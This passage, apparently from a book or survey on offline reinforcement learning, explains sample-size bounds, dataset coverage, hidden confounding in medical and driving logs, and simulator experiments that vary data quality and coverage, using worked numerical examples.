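A *tabular* task has few enough states for the learner to keep a separate entry for each. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many samples a pessimistic learner needs in such a task. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

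where *S* is the number of states, *C* is the coefficient of an optimal policy and ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so with a horizon of 100 the highest possible return is 100.

With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100, an error of 5 and a *C* of 10, the formula gives 1,000 × 10 × 100³ / 5², or 4×10⁸ samples. If *C* is 1,000, it gives 4×10¹⁰. At one decision per second, those samples would take about 13 and 1,270 years of continuous driving, respectively. Halving the acceptable error quadruples both figures. Doubling the horizon multiplies them by eight if the error stays at 5, but only by two if it stays at 5 per cent of the highest possible return.

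Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on these proportions in the worst case. The lower bound applies only to errors up to about 2.4 at this horizon, so the figures for an error of 5 depend on the upper bound alone.

The formula is better for comparing datasets than for deciding how many samples to collect. It omits the constant in Li and colleagues' guarantee, which is about three million and which they call conservative. Including that constant would raise 4×10⁸ samples to about 10¹⁵, and including the omitted logarithm would multiply that by about 50. The constant in their lower bound is about 1/25,000. For an error of 2 and a coefficient of 10, they have therefore proved that about 100,000 samples can be too few and that about 4×10¹⁷ are enough. A particular task may be easier than the worst case. The proof also assumes that the lines are independent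 and that the recorded state includes everything relevant, so the guarantee does not cover data with hidden confounders.

### When there are too many states for a table

The data-centre controller described earlier uses about 80 measurements. Even if engineers recorded each one only as high or low, there would be about 10²⁴ states. A learner for such a task has to generalise from recorded states to similar ones, so it estimates Q-values with a formula or a neural network. Theorists call this *function approximation*. They hoped it would make the required sample size depend on the complexity of the formula or network instead of the number of states.

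In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) examined the simplest case, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of *d* features. They assumed that this holds exactly for every policy and that the data covers all *d* features as evenly as possible. These favorable assumptions make learning easy in a one-step task, but in a task of *H* steps, any method can need on the order of (*d*/2)^*H* samples just to estimate the value of a given policy.

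With eight features, each step in the proof has four ordinary states, which the log covers, and a fifth state, which the log records transitions into but not out of. The fifth state's feature vector is half the sum of the other four states' vectors, so its estimated value is half the sum of their estimated values. Those four values are equal, so the fifth state's value is twice that of an ordinary state, and any error in the ordinary values doubles too. Bootstrapping passes the doubled error to the ordinary states one step earlier, and it doubles again in that step's fifth state. Over 20 steps, the error grows about a million times. To estimate the starting value to within a half, the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of about one in a million, which takes about 10¹² samples.

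In that example the data covers the features but not the states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) that the problem can remain even when the coefficient is finite. In their construction, every policy has a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner knows that one of two candidate Q-functions is exactly right. The number of samples the learner needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

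The learner in this construction chooses between a known payoff of 3/8 and a trip through one of many intermediate states, some of which no policy can ever reach. The log samples all of them equally and doesn't show which are reachable. Two worlds are possible:

- Half the intermediate states are reachable, and a trip through one succeeds a quarter of the time, so the known payoff is better.
- A quarter of them are reachable, and a trip succeeds half the time, so the trip is better.

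In both worlds, one line in eight from an intermediate state ends in success, and the unreachable states make the other totals match too. The learner can tell the worlds apart only from repeated lines that start in the same state, and these are rare until the log is large. For 10²⁴ states, the cube root is 10⁸, which is far fewer lines than a table would need, but function approximation is meant to remove the dependence on the number of states.

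Che compares the unreachable states to log entries from a cleaning robot on a shelf it could never reach by itself. Staged or synthetic data can fill gaps in coverage, but this result suggests that it is risky to stage situations that cannot arise in use.

Foster and colleagues found a similar barrier when all the data comes from policies that someone ran, but the learner receives it as separate transitions. Che, Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) showed that complete episodes overcome this barrier when the Q-values are linear. Their method needs about *C*⁴*H*⁷*d*⁴/ε² episodes. With a coefficient of *C* = 10, *H* = 20 steps, *d* = 8 features and an error of ε = 1, that is about 5×10¹⁶ episodes, more than the 10¹² samples in the exponential example. The requirement grows more slowly with task length than an exponential one, but the amount of data is still impractical.

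### The cost of passive data collection

These theorems take the dataset's coverage as given. Che credits Xiao and colleagues (2022) with proving that data collected by running a policy may not provide enough coverage, even if the learner can represent every policy's Q-values.

Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps with three buttons at each, and a wrong button ends the attempt. Someone who remembers which buttons failed opens the lock within 41 attempts. But in a log of random button presses, only about one attempt in 3.5 billion (3²⁰) reaches the end. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) defines a coefficient for whole sequences of decisions and shows that it can be as large as the single-step coefficient raised to the power of the sequence length.

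### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

In a tabular task, coverage of one good policy is enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that it is not enough with general function approximation, even under two further assumptions. The first is that the learner's candidate Q-functions include *Q*\*, the Q-function of an optimal policy. The second, called *Bellman completeness*, is that applying the Q-learning update to any candidate produces another candidate.

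The construction begins with a choice between two branches. The first immediately earns slightly more on average, by an amount Δ, and leads to a state where the recorded action earns 1. The second leads to a state where the recorded action earns 0 and two unrecorded actions are also available, one earning 1 and the other −2.

An optimal driver would earn a reward of 1 after either branch, so the branches' optimal Q-values differ only by Δ, the difference in their rewards at the fork. A learner that has only the log cannot safely try the unrecorded actions, so taking the wrong branch lowers its return by about 1. It can find the right branch by estimating the difference in noisy rewards at the fork, which takes about 10,000 samples if Δ is 0.01. It can also trace each branch to its end through matching intermediate states, which takes on the order of √S samples, where S is the number of states.

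The learner in this example has only four candidate Q-functions but still can't determine which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore separate estimating values from making decisions under the remaining uncertainty. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest loss in the worst plausible case, after discounting cases that fit the data poorly. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data don't show which, and a third action is certainly worth 0.99. Their method picks the third action, while a common form of pessimism picks one of the first two because it looks for the best action within a single pessimistic candidate.

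They also identify conditions that restore a useful guarantee, including a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With the penalty, they obtain the first sample-size guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case. Che reports an earlier positive result, by Golowich and Moitra (2024), for Bellman-complete tasks with linear Q-functions and deterministic rewards. That result is compatible with the negative one because the negative result concerns more general functions.

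### Why an accident-free log proves little

If 10,000 independent episodes contain no accident, the true accident rate may still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no accident is

$$(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.05$$

so the log cannot rule out such a rate with more than 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of accident-free episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million of them.

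This limit applies only to the drivers who produced the log. If a new policy produces each sequence of states and actions at most ten times as often as they did, its accident rate could be up to ten times theirs, so the limit rises to 30 in 10,000. If it produces sequences they never produced, the log alone sets no limit.

A guarantee about average return doesn't fill this gap. In the example with a horizon of 100, suppose a crash wipes out the entire return of 100. A policy that crashes in one episode in 20 and otherwise drives perfectly loses 5 on average, which is within the acceptable error. An accident rate of 3 in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.03. By the formula, guaranteeing an error that small requires about 10¹³ samples instead of 4×10⁸. Raising the crash penalty doesn't help, because all rewards in the theorem are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the crash in this example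 already loses as much return as possible. Even if engineers measure accidents separately from reward, the error in the estimated accident rate must be smaller than the rate itself.

Some proofs also set rare situations aside. In tasks with one decision per episode, Rashidinejad and colleagues group states below a certain frequency and show that together they have little effect on the average. They also note that if the coverage condition fails on a small share of the good policy's state-action pairs, the loss of return is limited. In the quiet-hours log, leaving out the stopped cars lowers the coefficient from 10 to 1.25 and the required sample size by a factor of eight. That may be worthwhile for average return, but the coverage condition then no longer includes the state where braking matters most.

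### Estimating the coefficient in practice

Engineers can rarely calculate the coefficient for a real dataset. They would need to know how often a good policy visits each state, but they don't yet have that policy and cannot run it. The result also depends on the worst-covered pair, whose frequency is usually the hardest to estimate. Braking for a stopped car makes up one line in 1,000 of the quiet-hours log. A sample of 1,000 lines has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such line, which would make the estimated coefficient infinite. One would give an estimate of 10, and two would give 5. With continuous measurements, almost every recorded state is unique, so engineers must first decide which states count as the same.

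Steier recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as how well the recorded features support a proposed decision, and withholding a policy when they indicate poor coverage. These checks can reveal an obvious gap, but they depend on the chosen features. If the features don't distinguish a wet bend from a dry one, a log of dry bends will appear to cover both.

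## Errors that more data does not remove

The sample-size guarantees in the previous section assume that the recorded state includes everything relevant to the decision. When it doesn't, a learner can have unlimited data on every action and still choose the wrong one.

### A useful drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, but the records leave out severity. A drug cuts deaths from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 8 per cent in mild ones. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they give the drug to 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the figures are:

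| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 400 | 100 | 160 + 8 = 168 | 33.6% |
| Did not get it | 100 | 400 | 50 + 40 = 90 | 18% |

A learner given only the death rates estimates that the drug nearly doubles the risk of dying, so its policy withholds the drug from everyone. The death rate then rises from 25.8 per cent under the doctors' existing practice to 30 per cent. Giving everyone the drug would have lowered it to 24 per cent.

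If doctors at a second hospital decided treatment by tossing a coin, and the drug there really did raise deaths from 18 to 33.6 per cent, its records would look exactly the same as the first hospital's. No algorithm could tell the two hospitals apart from the records alone. For the first hospital, more records only narrow the estimate around the wrong value. With 100 patients, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drug's apparent harm runs from about −1 to 32 percentage points. With a million, it runs from 15.4 to 15.8, although the drug actually reduces deaths there by 6 points.

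Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look good. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which doctors once prescribed partly to prevent heart disease. In a large observational study, women who took it had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among women given hormones that the investigators stopped that arm early.

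### Why pessimism does not help

Pessimistic methods have little to penalise here, because each action accounts for half the records. The concentrability coefficient is at most 2 for any policy, and with a million patients a penalty based on sample counts almost vanishes. BCQ and IQL would allow both actions because both are common. CQL would narrow the gap between their estimated values without reversing it. Behaviour cloning does a little better than these methods, but severity is missing from its data too. It would give the drug to a random half of patients, and 27 per cent would die.

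Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) make the same distinction between confounding and coverage in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*. In their simulated test, the demonstrator controlling the one-legged Hopper robot saw all 11 measurements of the robot's state, while the learner could not see the angle of the thigh joint. A learner practising without that angle reached less than half of normal performance, and values that CQL had learned from good demonstrations did not make up for the missing angle.

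A different kind of pessimism can account for hidden confounders. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an algorithm that considers a range of possible worlds consistent with the data, instead of counting samples. In the drug example, that range would include both hospitals.

### Small biases in long sequences

Confounding can be much worse when it affects every decision in a sequence. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example in which the actions have no effect. In a medical version, half of all patients will recover regardless of treatment, and the other half will not. Doctors notice faint signs of who will recover, and each day they give a useless drug to 54.5 per cent of those who will recover and 45.5 per cent of the rest.

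Of the patients who got the drug on a given day, 54.5 per cent recover, compared with 71 per cent of those who got it five days running and 97.5 per cent of those who got it 20 days running. Even with unlimited data, an evaluation that ignores the hidden signs therefore estimates a recovery rate of 97.5 per cent for "always treat" and 2.5 per cent for "never treat", although the true rate for both is 50 per cent.

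Confounding is much easier to handle when it badly affects only one decision, which Namkoong and colleagues think is the case in many real settings. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an emergency doctor may choose the first antibiotics partly because of an unrecorded illness, while later treatment follows standard protocols based on measured signs.

### Failures missing from the log

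A similar error can arise when an action's outcome affects whether that outcome is recorded. In test cars, for example, a safety driver takes over when a crash looks likely. Suppose a risky merge would cause 100 crashes in 1,000 attempts, and the safety driver prevents 95 of them. The log then shows a crash rate of 0.5 per cent, when the rate without a safety driver would be 10 per cent. Takeovers cause a further problem in the braking example from the first section. If the log marks the episode as over at the takeover, the learner counts no penalties after that point. Because every second of braking is penalised, being interrupted can score better than driving on safely.

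Failures may also destroy their own records. If one robot controller fails in 10 per cent of runs and half of those failures wipe the log, the failure rate in the surviving records is 5.3 per cent. A controller that fails in 7 per cent of runs and always saves its log will look worse. Collecting another year of data from both controllers won't correct this ranking.

In medicine, the outcome itself is often the missing entry. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because their symptoms have got worse. Their remedy uses the next recorded state, such as the following laboratory results, as evidence about the missing answer. They look for a function *b* of the state, the action and the next state that gives the right reward on average:

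$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1}) \mid R_t,S_t,A_t\big]=R_t$$

Suppose 60 per cent of patients feel well (a reward of 1) and the rest feel ill (a reward of 0). Nine in ten of the well patients answer the questionnaire, but only three in ten of the ill ones do, so 82 per cent of the answers are "well". Later tests come back normal for 90 per cent of well patients and 20 per cent of ill ones. The equation gives a normal test a value of 1.14 and an abnormal one a value of −0.29. Neither number makes sense as an individual reward, but substituting them for the missing answers brings the average reward back to exactly 0.6.

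The method can learn *b* from patients who answered if, among patients with the same true outcome, state and action, the test results are unrelated to whether a patient answers. The results must also differ enough between well and ill patients. If people who feel worse also skip the blood test, the method lacks the results it needs.

Wei and colleagues tested their estimation method on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The records had no missing rewards, so the researchers deleted 20 to 80 per cent of the rewards in a way that depended on their values. Of the estimates compared, theirs stayed closest to the one based on complete rewards. But that benchmark was also estimated from the same records, so the test can't reveal any effect of hidden confounders.

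Recorded actions can also be wrong in ways unrelated to timing. For example, a patient may take only part of a prescribed dose. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) study logs in which the recorded action is a noisy proxy for the real one. They also use the next state to infer which action was probably taken.

### Groups with few records

Under-representation can be a shortage of data or a bias, depending on what the log contains. Suppose a drug lowers deaths by 5 percentage points in most patients but raises them by 10 points in a group making up 2 per cent of the population. In 10,000 records, that group has 200 patients. If half got the drug and about 30 per cent died, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the harm could easily go unnoticed. A million records would cut the standard error to about 0.65 points. This is a shortage that more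 data fixes, as long as the records identify the group and doctors used both options in it for reasons that the records capture.

If the records do not identify the group, the learner can estimate only the average effect across the population, a reduction of 4.7 points. That estimate is badly wrong for the group, but the learner will recommend the drug to everyone, however many records it has. More data also does not help if the group's records are unrepresentative, for instance because only its sickest members reach the hospital, or if the policy is too simple to treat the group differently.

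The missing label may also have influenced treatment. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a patient's race can affect access to treatment but is typically missing from patient records. The data on a small racial group then has hidden confounding as well as few patients.

### Recording more variables

The most direct remedy is to record the confounder, which here is severity. The learner can then correct for the doctors' choices by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. Each severe patient who got the drug counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each mild one counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 160 deaths among severe patients and 8 among mild ones become 200 and 40, which gives the correct death rate of 24 per cent.

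The policy doesn't need severity as an input when it is in use. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies variables that are in the log but unavailable when the policy is used, perhaps because the law forbids a decision tool to use socioeconomic data. Engineers often drop such variables before training, which brings the bias back. In simulations, policies trained this way got worse as the dropped variables had more influence on past decisions, and the confidence intervals for the policies' value often did not contain the true value.

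Keeping a variable in the training data removes the bias, but a policy may still need to see that variable when it chooses an action. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, Kim and colleagues found that correcting for the withheld variables made little difference to the learned policy. Letting the policy see the disease subtype clearly improved results, while letting it see a cognitive test score and four biomarkers barely improved them. In the drug example, knowing a patient's severity when choosing treatment would not improve the decision, because the drug helps both groups.

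All of this assumes that the log now includes every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that nobody can verify this assumption from offline data. Adding records from more hospitals doesn't solve the problem, since doctors there probably also favour sicker patients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses the harder problem of learning from several confounded settings and applying the result in a different one.

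### Bounding the hidden factor

When the confounder stays hidden, analysts can assume a limit on its influence and work out the range of outcomes that the data then allows. Kallus and Zhou use a limit Γ on how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the probability of treatment given the recorded facts *x*, and *e*(*x*,*u*) is the probability given both *x* and the hidden factor *u*. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the drug example, the odds of treatment given *x* alone are even, while the true odds are 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the smallest valid Γ is 4.

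With Γ = 4, each patient who got the drug may stand for anything from 1.25 to 5 patients. Of the 500 who got it, 332 survived, and they stand for at least 332 × 1.25 = 415 patients. At most 585 in 1,000 would therefore die if everyone got the drug. The 168 who died stand for at least 210, so the death rate is between 21 and 58.5 per cent. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table:

| Assumed Γ | Deaths if everyone gets the drug | Deaths if no one does |
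|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 28–42% | 15–22.5% |
| 2 | 25.2–50.2% | 13.5–27% |
| 4 | 21–58.5% | 11.3–45% |
| **Truth** | **24%** | **30%** |

The ranges first touch when Γ is about 1.87. A hospital that assumed a limit of 1.5 would wrongly conclude that withholding the drug is safer even in the worst case. With the correct limit, the ranges contain the true values but overlap too much to rank the two options.

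Whether patients get the drug depends on the decision rule. Hess and colleagues, who derive the tightest possible ranges, choose the policy with the best worst case. That rule would withhold the drug, because 45 per cent is lower than 58.5 per cent. As a result, 30 per cent of patients would die. Kallus and Zhou change a baseline policy only if doing so is an improvement in every case the limit allows. Their rule would keep the baseline here, so the result is good if the baseline treats everyone and bad if it treats no one. They guarantee that the learned policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, if Γ is large enough.

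The data can't determine Γ. A common way to choose it is to leave out each recorded variable in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden factor is no more influential than any of them. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies a related idea to a sepsis simulator where 20 per cent of patients have diabetes that the learner can't see. It uses the most influential recorded vital sign as a guide to the influence of diabetes. Both approaches fail if the hidden factor matters more than every recorded variable, as severity easily might.

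Allowing for hidden factors can change the recommended policy. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied such limits to data on Head Start, an American preschool programme. The standard method produced a policy that enrolled no children, whereas the method that allowed for hidden factors produced one that favoured children from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers.

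For sequences of decisions, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same kind of limit to each decision. The ranges are more useful when only one decision is confounded. In a simulated sepsis ward where a hidden factor affected only the first choice of antibiotics, Namkoong and colleagues could still show that antibiotics were better with a Γ of up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 using a cruder bound. Their Γ compares two patients with identical records, which gives larger numbers. By that measure, the drug example has a Γ of 16.

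The method in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does not use Γ. At each step, it assumes that any action the demonstrator did not take would have brought the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible state. The paper tests the method on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. In the tennis-like game Pong, the hidden part included the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better than they were.

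On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, ordinary Q-learning from the demonstrations averaged 0.10 and the worst-case method averaged 1.04. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because a program that learned by trial and error on the same partly hidden screen scored only 0.13 in the same number of steps. A player can also manage without the hidden parts of the screen, at least in Pong. In the drug example, the worst-case method would withhold the drug, because the worst-case death rate is 59 per cent without the drug and 66.8 per cent with it.

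### Instruments and proxies

An *instrumental variable* shifts the decision, affects the outcome only through that decision, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses the decision to admit a newborn to intensive care, where doctors respond to signs of severity that are missing from the data. The distance from the family's home to a hospital with a newborn intensive care unit might serve as an instrument, if families who live nearby don't differ in other ways that affect the baby's health.

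In the drug example, suppose two consultants are on duty in alternate weeks and see similar patients. The first gives the drug to 90 per cent of severe cases and 40 per cent of mild ones. The second gives it to 70 per cent of severe cases and no mild ones. In the first consultant's weeks, 65 per cent of patients get the drug and 25.1 per cent die. In the second's, 35 per cent get it and 26.5 per cent die. Dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in treatment gives −1.4/0.30, an estimated reduction in deaths of about 4.7 percentage points.

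The estimate now has the correct sign, but the average effect is 6 points. The estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on who is on duty, and these are mostly mild cases. Jin and colleagues point out that the estimate is hard to use in a policy because nobody can identify these patients in advance. They add that credible instruments are hard to find.

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor imperfectly. For example, a nurse's triage score might be high for 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones. Simply adding the score to the state isn't enough, because the drug still looks harmful in both the high-score and low-score groups. Among patients with high scores, 39.1 per cent die with the drug and 37.7 per cent without it. Among those with low scores, the figures are 17.8 and 11.1 per cent.

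If analysts know the score's error rates, they can correct for them. Of the patients who got the drug, 74 per cent have high scores, so 80 per cent of the patients who got it must be severe. A similar calculation for the deaths gives the true death rates of 40 and 8 per cent. When the error rates are unknown, analysts can use a second proxy instead. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies in this way to correct the rewards in a learned model of the environment.

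These methods require the relationship between the proxy and the hidden factor to be invertible. A score that was high for half of severe cases and half of mild ones would not help distinguish the two. If the relationship is weak, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. The score must also depend only on severity, so it would be a poor proxy if nurses recorded it after seeing how the patient responded to the drug.

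### Randomising some decisions

Doctors could also decide by coin toss whether some patients get the drug. Because the toss doesn't depend on severity, comparing the two groups gives the drug's average effect without any assumption about what the records omit. About 1,700 randomised patients would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 24 and 30 per cent, whereas comparing patients in a million ordinary records would still get the direction of the effect wrong.

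This assumes that patients get the treatment the coin assigns, that the hospital follows up with all of them, and that they resemble the patients the policy will later treat. Testing sequences of decisions requires far more patients, because with ten yes-or-no decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would follow any particular course of treatment by chance. Randomising is also acceptable only when doctors are unsure which option is better, and misleading records can make them wrongly confident. An ethics committee that saw death rates of 33.6 and 18 per cent might refuse to let a coin toss decide who gets the drug.

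## Simulator experiments that vary quality and coverage

Most simulator experiments that vary the dataset but keep the task fixed compare data from skilled behaviour with data from varied behaviour. Which works better depends on the learning method, the reward and how closely the test conditions resemble the data.

### Scoring a dataset

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and colleagues give every dataset the two scores that the first section described in words. Trajectory quality (TQ) places the dataset's average return $\bar g$ on a scale that runs from a random policy's data to an expert's:

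$$\mathrm{TQ}(D)=\frac{\bar g(D)-\bar g(D_{\min})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}})-\bar g(D_{\min})}$$

State-action coverage (SACo) is a ratio of counts, where *u* is the number of distinct state-action pairs:

$$\mathrm{SACo}(D)=\frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the one-decision braking task from the first section, the random driver's six entries averaged −18 and covered all six combinations, while the careful driver's averaged −0.5. Suppose the random driver sets the bottom of the quality scale and the reference for coverage, and the careful driver sets the top of the quality scale. Two new drivers then score as follows:

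| Driver | Long gap | Short gap | Average return | TQ | SACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | coast twice, brake gently once | brake gently twice, brake hard once | −1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Distracted | coast three times | brake gently twice, coast once | −17 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A single collision lowers the quality of the distracted driver's log from 1 to almost 0. But of the two logs, only that one shows what happens when a driver coasts at a short gap.

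Schweighofer and colleagues used six tasks: two standard control problems, two grid mazes and two simplified Atari games. They first trained DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, by trial and error, and then built five kinds of dataset:

- *random*, from a policy that picks actions at random;
- *expert*, from the fully trained DQN policy;
- *mixed*, with 80 per cent random data and 20 per cent expert data;
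- *noisy*, from the expert with a 20 per cent chance of a random action at each step;
- *replay*, containing everything DQN experienced while it was learning.

Five repetitions gave 150 datasets. Training nine algorithms five times on each took 6,750 runs. DQN and two close variants, which don't keep the policy near the recorded actions, needed high coverage to do well. Behaviour cloning needed high-quality data, on which it was competitive with the best offline methods. BCQ, CQL and a third method that stays close to the data did well when either quality or coverage was high. The replay data combined fairly good behaviour with broad coverage, which may explain why most algorithms did well on it.

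These results are more favourable than a practitioner should expect. In the six tasks, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so one example of each state-action pair is enough. Schweighofer and colleagues also scored each run by its best policy from any point in training, which they found by testing policies in the simulator. A hospital cannot choose among versions of a treatment policy this way.

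### Changing coverage directly

An expert dataset is usually both better and narrower than a random one, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of coverage. To address this, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) made two versions of their datasets in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*. They left one as the behaviour policy produced it and ensured that the other included every state-action pair at least once. They trained DQN and CQL on both versions in six simple tasks.

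Full coverage greatly improved DQN, even when the rest of the data came from a nearly optimal policy. CQL gained little because it already learned well from narrow data of that quality. Its penalty keeps inaccurate value estimates for rare actions from spreading to the states a good policy visits.

Both algorithms did worse when most of the data came from policies far from the optimal one, even though the dataset contained every state-action pair. Santos and colleagues think such data slows the spread of correct values. Bootstrapping passes values back one step at a time, and it works poorly when the transitions that connect a good outcome to earlier states make up a tiny share of the training data.

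They also constructed a small example in which the proportions alone decide what the learner gets wrong. In the first state, action 1 earns 100 and nearly always ends the episode, while action 2 costs 10 and leads to the second state. There, action 1 costs 35 and action 2 earns 30. The correct choices are action 1 and then, if the second state comes up, action 2. But the learner's formula is too simple for the task. It forces the estimate for action 1 in the second state to be 1.25 times the estimate for action 1 in the first, so both estimates are a compromise between a large gain and a loss. Solving for that compromise gives these values:

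| Share of action-1 lines from the first state | First state: action 1 / action 2 | Second state: action 1 / action 2 | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.4 / 20 | 13.0 / 30 | second state only |
| 50% | 22.1 / 20 | 27.6 / 30 | both |
| 60% | 34.9 / 33.6 | 43.6 / 30 | first state only |
| 70% | 49.0 / 51.3 | 61.3 / 30 | neither |

All four logs cover every action, and adding a million more lines in the same proportions would not change the choices. A neural network is far more flexible than this formula, but its estimates for similar situations also depend on each other.

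Santos and colleagues prove that if nobody knows which policy will be best, the safest plan is to spread the data evenly over all state-action pairs. The reasoning resembles that for the concentrability coefficient. The hardest policy to evaluate is one that spends all its time on the rarest pair, and an even spread makes that pair as common as possible. In their experiments, evenly spread data did well but was not always the best. On a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, DQN achieved 94 per cent of the maximum reward with evenly spread data and 97 per cent with a noisy expert's data, which covered 68 per cent of the pairs.

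### When varied data is enough

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* that sufficiently varied data can make special offline methods unnecessary. A program first explores a simulated body without any task, for example by seeking out states that it predicts badly or has rarely visited. The researchers then choose a task and add its rewards to the data, and an offline learner trains on the result. The same exploration data can serve many tasks because only the rewards change.

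Yarats and colleagues compared cloning and three offline methods with TD3, a successor to DDPG that has no protection against extrapolation error. With a million steps of exploration data, TD3 usually beat all four. On a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 106 per cent higher on average over four tasks with exploration data than with data from an agent that had been learning to stand. When they mixed the two kinds of data in a dataset of fixed size, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks with 25 per cent exploration data as with 100 per cent.

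The exploration programs did not always find useful states. With a simulated robot arm, they spent too much time outside the arm's workspace, where there was little reward, and purely random actions gave better data. On a running task with a more complicated body, the learned policy performed well below the best known result.

Varied data can even harm methods designed for offline use. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding data from other tasks cut the performance of three such methods, including IQL, by more than half on a simulated humanoid, while plain TD3 improved. These tests used small networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Yarats and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggest that methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour do poorly when that behaviour comes from a mixture of agents pursuing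 different goals.

Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang found in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) that random data can also produce a good policy in factory scheduling. A scheduler assigns the operations of many jobs to machines and tries to finish the last operation as early as possible. The team used schedules from four sources to train an offline method that includes CQL's penalty. The last column shows how much longer the learned policy's schedules took than the best known ones, on average across the test problems.

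| Source of schedules | Schedules per training problem | SACo | TQ | Excess time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispatching rules | 16 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both of these | 216 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

The random scheduler's excess was 28.2 per cent, so the policy did far better than the data it learned from. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to two features of scheduling. First, the reward after each decision measures exactly how much that decision lengthened the schedule. Second, every schedule has the same number of steps, so bad choices never end an episode early, and random choices reach the late stages as often as good ones do.

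They checked this explanation by removing each feature in turn on a smaller set of problems. When every step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode, the excess for the policy trained on random data rose from 11.6 to 39.1 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for the policy trained on dispatching rules. When the reward came only at the end, the excess was 13.7 per cent with random data and 12.9 per cent with the genetic algorithm's data. Random driving resembles the first test because a crash soon ends the recording.

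The preference for random data was also weak. On the smaller set of problems, the four sources differed by less than the usual variation between training runs, and IQL showed no preference for random data. The coverage advantage comes partly from volume, since there were about six times as many random schedules as dispatching-rule schedules. But volume can't explain all of it, because the genetic algorithm supplied twice as many schedules as the random scheduler and covered less than half as many pairs.

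### When good demonstrations are better

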